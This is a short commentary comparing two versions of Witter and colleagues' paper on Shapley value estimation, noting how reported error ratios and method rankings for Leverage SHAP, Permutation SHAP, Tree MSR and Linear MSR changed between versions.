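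Witter and colleagues reran the main comparisons for the current version, which gives a little more evidence. Leverage SHAP again beats Permutation SHAP on mean error but loses on median error on NHANES and Breast Cancer. The same now happens on Communities, where Leverage SHAP had won on both summaries in the earlier version, with a median error 1.7 times lower. If the rerun used the same test points, the repeated results on NHANES and Breast Cancer are less independent than they look.

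The headline figures also changed. Tree MSR's advantage over Leverage SHAP rose from 2.6 to 3.4, and its advantage for general probabilistic values rose from 215 to 390. All four figures are ratios of means, so the choice of summary cannot explain the change. The geometric mean of the eight ratios between Tree MSR and Leverage SHAP rose from 2.7 to about 5 in the current version. Tree MSR still does worse than Leverage SHAP on Real Estate.

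The winner of one close comparison changed between versions of Witter and colleagues' paper, even though both versions used average error as the summary. In the earlier version, Linear MSR's average error was 16% lower than Leverage SHAP's, which they described as a marginal improvement. In the current version it is 17% higher, and they call the two methods comparable.
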